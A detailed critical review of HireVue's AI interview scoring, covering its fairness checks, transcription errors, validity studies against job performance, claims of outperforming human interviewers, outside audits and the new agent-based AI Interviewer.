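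HireVue had to estimate which groups in the formula applicants belonged to. Because of privacy concerns, it had no self-reported data on sex, age or ethnicity for the applicants whose answers trained the competency models. It used another model to infer these from still images of the video and, in the teaching study, from names as well. The company had stopped scoring faces but still used them to sort people for its fairness checks. It reports that this model is right 99% of the time for gender, 91% for age and 87% for ethnicity. Errors can make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. With two groups of equal size and 13% of each mislabelled as the other, a true gap of .20 would show up as about .15.

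A worked example in the 2021 white paper by Leutner and colleagues shows a model before and after HireVue reduced a difference between men and women, but it contains an error. Agreement with human ratings fell from .58 to .55, while the adverse impact ratio (the women's pass rate divided by the men's) reportedly rose from .76 to .93. The later ratio is correct, since 64% of women and 69% of men passed. The earlier one is given as 53%/80% = .76, but 53 divided by 80 is .66. The men's pass rate may be a misprint for 70%, which would give .76. Or the pass rates may be right and the ratio wrong, since with equal numbers of men and women the overall pass rate would be 66.5% both before and after the change. Either way, the model failed the 0.8 test before the change and passed it afterwards.

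That pass holds only for the cut-off in the example. If scores follow a bell curve, pass rates of 64% and 69% imply a gap of about .14 standard deviations. If an employer set the cut-off to take only the top 10% of men, about 7.8% of women would pass, a ratio of .78.

### Transcription errors, short answers and the outside audit

A penalty in the regression cannot correct transcription errors. HireVue's 2025 statement gives Rev.ai's average word error rate for US English as below 10%, compared with 17–24% in the company's 2020 book chapter. Rates across White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants ranged from 7% to 10%, or roughly 18 to 25 wrong words in a 250-word answer. The other services HireVue tested had rates of 15–30%. The statement does not give each group's rate.

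Averages by ethnicity can hide larger differences between accents. HireVue also compared native and non-native speakers, but reports only that Rev.ai did better than its competitors. An error rate also doesn't show how much the errors affect the score, since mishearing "the" counts the same as missing "not". A more useful test would be to score each answer from both Rev.ai's transcript and a careful human one, then compare the change in score across accents.

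If an answer has too few intelligible words, HireVue withholds the AI score and flags the answer for a person to review. The cause may be a short reply, a bad microphone or speech that the software can't follow. Withholding the score is better than scoring a garbled transcript, but it may send people with strong accents or speech impairments to human review more often. HireVue says this affects only a small proportion of applicants and that it monitors the rate for each customer, but it gives no rates by accent or disability.

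HireVue also cites a 2020 audit of its early-career assessments, which it commissioned from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing. The auditors considered how the assessments might affect different groups and concluded that they "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The conclusion does not cover custom models or how accurately the scores predict performance, and it predates the 19 separately tuned language models that HireVue now uses.

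## Checking the scores against job performance

HireVue's two main sets of evidence on outcomes at work are about different products. The 2021 white paper by Leutner and colleagues lists six studies as examples of custom models. Liff and colleagues later tested the competency models against performance in five organizations.

### Six studies of custom models

| Job | Outcome | Design | Initial sample size | AUC | Correlation |
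|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Safety behaviour | Concurrent | 710 | .72 | .34 |
| Call-centre reservation sales, hospitality | Sales | Predictive | 404 | .71 | .25 |
| Retail sales associate | Staying for one year | Predictive | 696 | .68 | .29 |
| Technology sales representative | Sales | Predictive | 380 | .75 | .42 |
| Flight attendant | Hiring outcomes | Predictive | 53,194 | .81 | .49 |
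| Tutor | Clients' ratings | Predictive | 6,345 | .71 | .35 |

The highest correlation, .49 for flight attendants, is with hiring outcomes, so it shows only that the scores agreed with the airline's decisions. If recruiters saw the scores before deciding, the scores may have influenced those decisions. The study also avoided range restriction, because every applicant has a hiring outcome. Without the airline, the highest correlation is .42, and the average weighted by sample size drops from .47 to .34.

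In 2020, HireVue also reported an average of .47, across 20 studies and 83,569 people, to Richard Landers, an I-O psychologist who was auditing its assessments. In his summary, published by HireVue (2021), Landers noted that the company had labelled the outcomes, for instance as job performance or turnover, without describing them in enough depth. If the airline study was among the 20, it made up 64% of the total sample, and the average mostly reflected hiring decisions. The 20 correlations ranged from .25 to .63, so if the white paper's six studies come from the same collection, they are not simply HireVue's best results. Leutner and colleagues don't explain how they chose them.

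AUC, the other measure in the table, is the chance that a random person from the better group (safe drivers, for example) outscores a random person from the worse group. Guessing would give .50. HireVue must have divided employees into groups to calculate AUC for sales, but the white paper doesn't give the cutoff. The hospitality and tutoring studies have the same AUC but correlations of .25 and .35. This could happen if one group was much smaller than the other in the hospitality study, or if HireVue left out middling performers when it calculated the AUC.

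The white paper gives only an "initial" sample size for each study, which may be much larger than the number of people with outcome data. In one call centre that Liff and colleagues studied, the breakdown by gender includes more than 12,000 applicants, but the correlation with performance is based on 180 people. If all 380 technology sales representatives had sales records, the 95% confidence interval for their correlation would be about .33 to .50. With records for only 100 of them, it would be about .24 to .57.

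It is also unclear whether HireVue calculated the six correlations on people the models had not been trained on. The white paper describes cross-validation as part of HireVue's process, and a note to its table of agreement with human ratings says those figures are out-of-sample. The table of outcomes has no such note. Landers found that many of the validity estimates for HireVue's games seemed to come from the same people used to develop the scoring. If that also happened with the interviews, the correlations are too high.

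Some of the six models may also have scored more than words. The 2020 book chapter by Leutner and Aichholzer described models that used voice and face, and it also includes a sample of 710. If this is the same study, the result for drivers may not apply to a model that scores only transcripts.

### Five tests of the competency models

| Job | Competencies scored | Outcome | Design | People | Correlation |
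|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales, call centre | Drive for results and initiative | Revenue relative to marketing spend | Predictive | 228 | .27 |
| Call centre of a sporting goods chain | Adaptability, communication, composure, dependability, service orientation | Supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer ratings, combined | Predictive | 165 | .23 |
| Customer service, insurance call centre | Communication, composure, dependability, problem solving, team orientation | Customer satisfaction | Concurrent | 259 | .26 |
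| Maintenance, large manufacturer | Safety and compliance | Supervisor's rating | Predictive | 292 | .20 |
| Customer service, insurance call centre | Composure, problem solving | Supervisor's rating | Predictive | 180 | .23 |

The samples contain 1,124 people in total, and the weighted average correlation is .24. This is better evidence than the white paper's table in one important respect, because overfitting to these employees can't have inflated the results. HireVue had already trained the models on ratings of other people's interviews. The sample sizes also count only people with outcome data. If the true correlation is the same everywhere, it is likely between about .18 and .29, allowing for sampling error.

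In the concurrent study, 259 customer service agents already working for a healthcare company answered four interview questions. The models scored each answer for the competency its question targeted, and scored all four together for communication. Liff and colleagues combined the five scores and compared the result with a survey that customers filled in after a call or chat. The survey asked how satisfied customers were with the service and with the resolution of their problem, and how likely they were to recommend the company. The correlation was .26, which is respectable given that some of the survey answers must depend on company prices and policies that agents don't control.

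The maintenance workers answered a question about safety when they applied. After three months on the job, their supervisors rated their overall effectiveness on a three-point scale, from not meeting expectations to exceeding them. The correlation between the interview scores and these ratings was .20, the lowest of the five. A low correlation was to be expected because the score was based on a single answer, the safety model had the lowest retest reliability of any competency, and the supervisors were rating much more than safety.

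Liff and colleagues conclude that the models can predict performance across a wide variety of jobs and industries. But four of the five samples come from call centres, where speaking clearly is a large part of the work. None of the five includes managers or professional staff, and the paper doesn't explain how HireVue selected the five organizations.

All five correlations are uncorrected because the researchers had little information about how employers had used the interview alongside other tests, so the true relation among applicants could well be stronger. Suppose the scores of those hired varied only 80% as much as the scores of all applicants. The standard correction for range restriction would raise .24 to about .30. If the performance measure also had a reliability of .60, dividing by the square root of .60 would raise the correlation with actual performance to about .38. Both inputs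 are invented, so .38 is not an estimate of HireVue's validity, but the calculation shows why .24 is not directly comparable with the corrected .42 that Sackett and colleagues give for structured interviews.

The white paper's results can't be assumed to apply to the competency models, even though its summary gives the range of .25 to .49 for "interview assessments" in general. A custom model can use anything in the answers that correlates with sales at one company. A competency model is trained to predict raters' judgments of an answer, which helps only to the extent that those judgments are related to performance. The highest correlations with rated performance in HireVue's research, .48 to .56, also came from models trained on one organization's staff, in this case the teachers in the study by Rottman and colleagues.

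Custom models require many employees who do similar work and whom the employer evaluates consistently, and they may fail if the job changes. The two sets of studies differ in jobs, outcomes and methods, so the gap between .34 and .24 does not isolate the effect of custom training.

### The comparison with human interviewers

On a help page for customers, HireVue says its model is "better at predicting than human evaluators". It attributes this to the model being unbiased, looking at around 25,000 data points and comparing candidates on a scale no person could manage. None of this is evidence of better prediction, and the page gives no figures to support the claim. In its older, undated statement, HireVue called the superiority of its approach "proven", also without supporting figures.

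A fair test would have people and the model score the same recordings, then compare both sets of scores with the same employees' performance. Liff and colleagues could not do this because nobody had collected independent human ratings in the five organizations. Instead, they compared the models' .24 with an uncorrected average of .32 for structured interviews rated by people, which Sackett and colleagues had pooled from 105 results. They describe the models' predictive validity as similar, "albeit slightly lower". This finding by HireVue's own researchers runs counter to the company's help page.

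The practical difference is small. At a correlation of .24, about 58 of every 100 applicants who score in the top half would also perform in the top half, compared with 60 at .32, by the arcsine formula. The comparison is also rough, because the jobs, questions and outcomes differ, and two of HireVue's five samples had scores for only one competency. The custom models do better, averaging .34 with the airline excluded, but only if those correlations come from people the models had not been trained on.

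In its 2025 statement, HireVue promises "greater accuracy" than traditional interviews led by people, but the accuracy test it describes measures only agreement with human ratings.

The help page also tells customers that when a recruiter disagrees with a score, the model has usually picked up signs of future performance while the recruiter has responded to how likeable the candidate is. HireVue admits that the model can be wrong, particularly about unusual answers, and that a recruiter will understand technical detail and industry jargon better. A recruiter has good reason, then, to watch the recording when a specialist gets a low score.

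HireVue has a stronger case on saving time. Liff and colleagues calculate that an employer with 25,000 applicants a year would save about 12,500 hours if each interview takes a person 30 minutes to rate. They suggest using the model early in hiring, in place of a recruiter's phone screen. If the phone screen is an unstructured chat, the model may well predict job performance better, since Sackett and colleagues put the validity of unstructured interviews at only .19 even after correction. But HireVue has not published a direct comparison with phone screens.

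A cheap test can also improve selection because an employer can give it to every applicant. Suppose the phone company has 1,000 applicants and wants to take 100 to the next stage. If the model scores all of them and its scores correlate with performance at .24, the top 100 should perform about .42 standard deviations better than the average applicant. If recruiters have time to interview only 200 applicants picked at random, and the recruiters' ratings correlate with performance at .32, the top 100 should perform only about .26 standard deviations better than average. Recruiters would do best if they could interview all 1,000, with an advantage of .56. An employer that can already screen applicants well from their application forms would gain less from the model.

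Scoring every answer by the same rule may help prediction too, but any such benefit is already included in the .24.

### Outside assessments

The most thorough outside review of the psychology behind HireVue's assessments is an audit that Landers carried out through his firm, Landers Workforce Science. HireVue arranged it as one of a series of third-party audits, according to Mondragon (2021) in *Independent audit affirms the scientific foundation of HireVue assessments*. HireVue later announced a research fellowship with Landers, though this doesn't show that the audit was biased.

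Landers spent 18 hours in meetings and reviewing documents before drafting his report, and took the assessments himself as an applicant would. HireVue collected 983 pages of documentation for him and commented on the draft, but he chose the final wording. He did not run the models on new data or collect performance ratings. According to the summary HireVue published, his conclusions are only as accurate as the information he received.

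He found that HireVue generally met or exceeded industry standards, a finding HireVue (2021) quoted in its press release. He was especially impressed by how the company analyses a job before choosing which competencies to test. But he recommended that HireVue put its evidence on job outcomes in its technical manuals, and he wanted more proof that a model trained on one set of questions works on others for the same competency.

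Landers also described a study of cosmetics sales staff before and after their employer adopted HireVue. The 1,084 people in the 2019 group sold more than the 470 in the 2017 group, by .18 standard deviations for average ticket sales and .24 for units sold. Landers noted that the economy had strengthened over the same period and that the study did not control for outside causes, so HireVue may not have caused the difference.

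HireVue now claims far more research than it has described publicly. It advertises more than 1,300 validation studies and a 33% difference in retention between the best- and worst-fitting candidates, based on nearly a million retail hires. It doesn't say whether the 33% is a relative difference or a gap in percentage points, or how it defines the two groups.

Other researchers have raised problems that could affect HireVue's scores, but they did not test its models. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI*, Akshat Lakhiwal and three colleagues studied hundreds of online job seekers for the journal *Information Systems Research*. Participants reported exaggerating considerably more when they knew AI would evaluate their recorded interviews. The AI tool scored exaggerators as highly as people who described the same qualifications honestly, while human evaluators generally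 gave exaggerators lower scores.

The university does not name the tool. Participants in one experiment were told that the system assessed facial expressions as well as keywords, which doesn't match HireVue's current product. Still, a model that uses only a transcript has no obvious way to tell a true story from an invented one. The concurrent study of customer service agents would not show this problem, because people who already have the job have little reason to exaggerate. The four predictive studies used real applicants, so their correlations of .20 to .27 already reflect whatever exaggeration took place. Lakhiwal's team also found that explaining what the AI assessed restored authentic behaviour to the level seen with human evaluators. HireVue's consent notice, which tells applicants how the AI evaluates their answers, may therefore help.

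A score can also be unjustified because the answer contains too little evidence. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, distinguishes an answer that shows poor practice from one that shows neither good nor poor practice. An applicant who talks fluently about valuing teamwork but describes nothing they did has given the second kind of answer. HireVue does not score short or unintelligible answers, but it would apparently still score a long, clear answer that is uninformative.

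Alsayed tested ways of detecting such answers on 540 responses written by a language model, using 216 of them for the final test. When language models scored the answers directly, they reached a firm recommendation in 71% of cases and disagreed with the reference judgement in 2.0% of those. When they had to classify the evidence first, they reached a recommendation in 93% of cases and disagreed in 4.5% of those. A further check withheld recommendations that changed when the same answer was reworded. It blocked 11 more decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference. Withholding doubtful scores can therefore send many sound ones to human review. The reference judgements were made with AI assistance, and the experiment involved no real applicants or HireVue models.

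Alsayed also cites research on algorithmic hiring that found gaps between vendors' claims about their assessments and the validation evidence behind them. That research did not measure how well HireVue's scores predict job performance.

### The voice-based AI Interviewer

In June 2026 Hirevue launched AI Interviewer, which talks with applicants. According to the company's science page, it uses four AI agents: one turns a job description into an interview script, one conducts the conversation, one scores it, and one enforces the rules. Hirevue reports that it has tested whether the first agent picks relevant questions, whether interviews are consistent and fair, and whether the controls work. Under the heading "validity of evaluation", it reports that it tested whether the scoring agent produces consistent scores, which concerns reliability rather than validity. The page gives no correlation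 between AI Interviewer scores and human ratings or job performance.

The results for the older models don't supply this missing evidence, because several parts of the test have changed. HireVue's psychologists wrote the questions for the competency models, and the company checked that a model could reproduce human ratings of the answers. Landers praised HireVue for refusing to score new questions from clients in the standard interview. A script that an agent writes for each job hasn't been checked this way unless HireVue limits the agent to questions the company has already tested.

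Making the interview conversational also weakens the guarantee that every applicant gets the same interview. Liff and colleagues recognize that follow-up questions could draw out more job-related behaviour than a recording without prompts, so AI Interviewer might predict performance better than the older product. But if it asks one applicant a helpful follow-up and another an unhelpful one, their scores will partly reflect the questions they got. Hirevue could measure this by interviewing the same people twice and comparing their scores.

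Evidence on performance will take longer. Supervisors in the maintenance study rated new employees after three months of work, and AI Interviewer has been on sale for less than six months. Hirevue could start by recording the scores of everyone early customers hire, without showing the scores to recruiters, and later comparing them with performance ratings. If people also rated the same conversations, the company would have its first direct comparison between its model and human evaluators.
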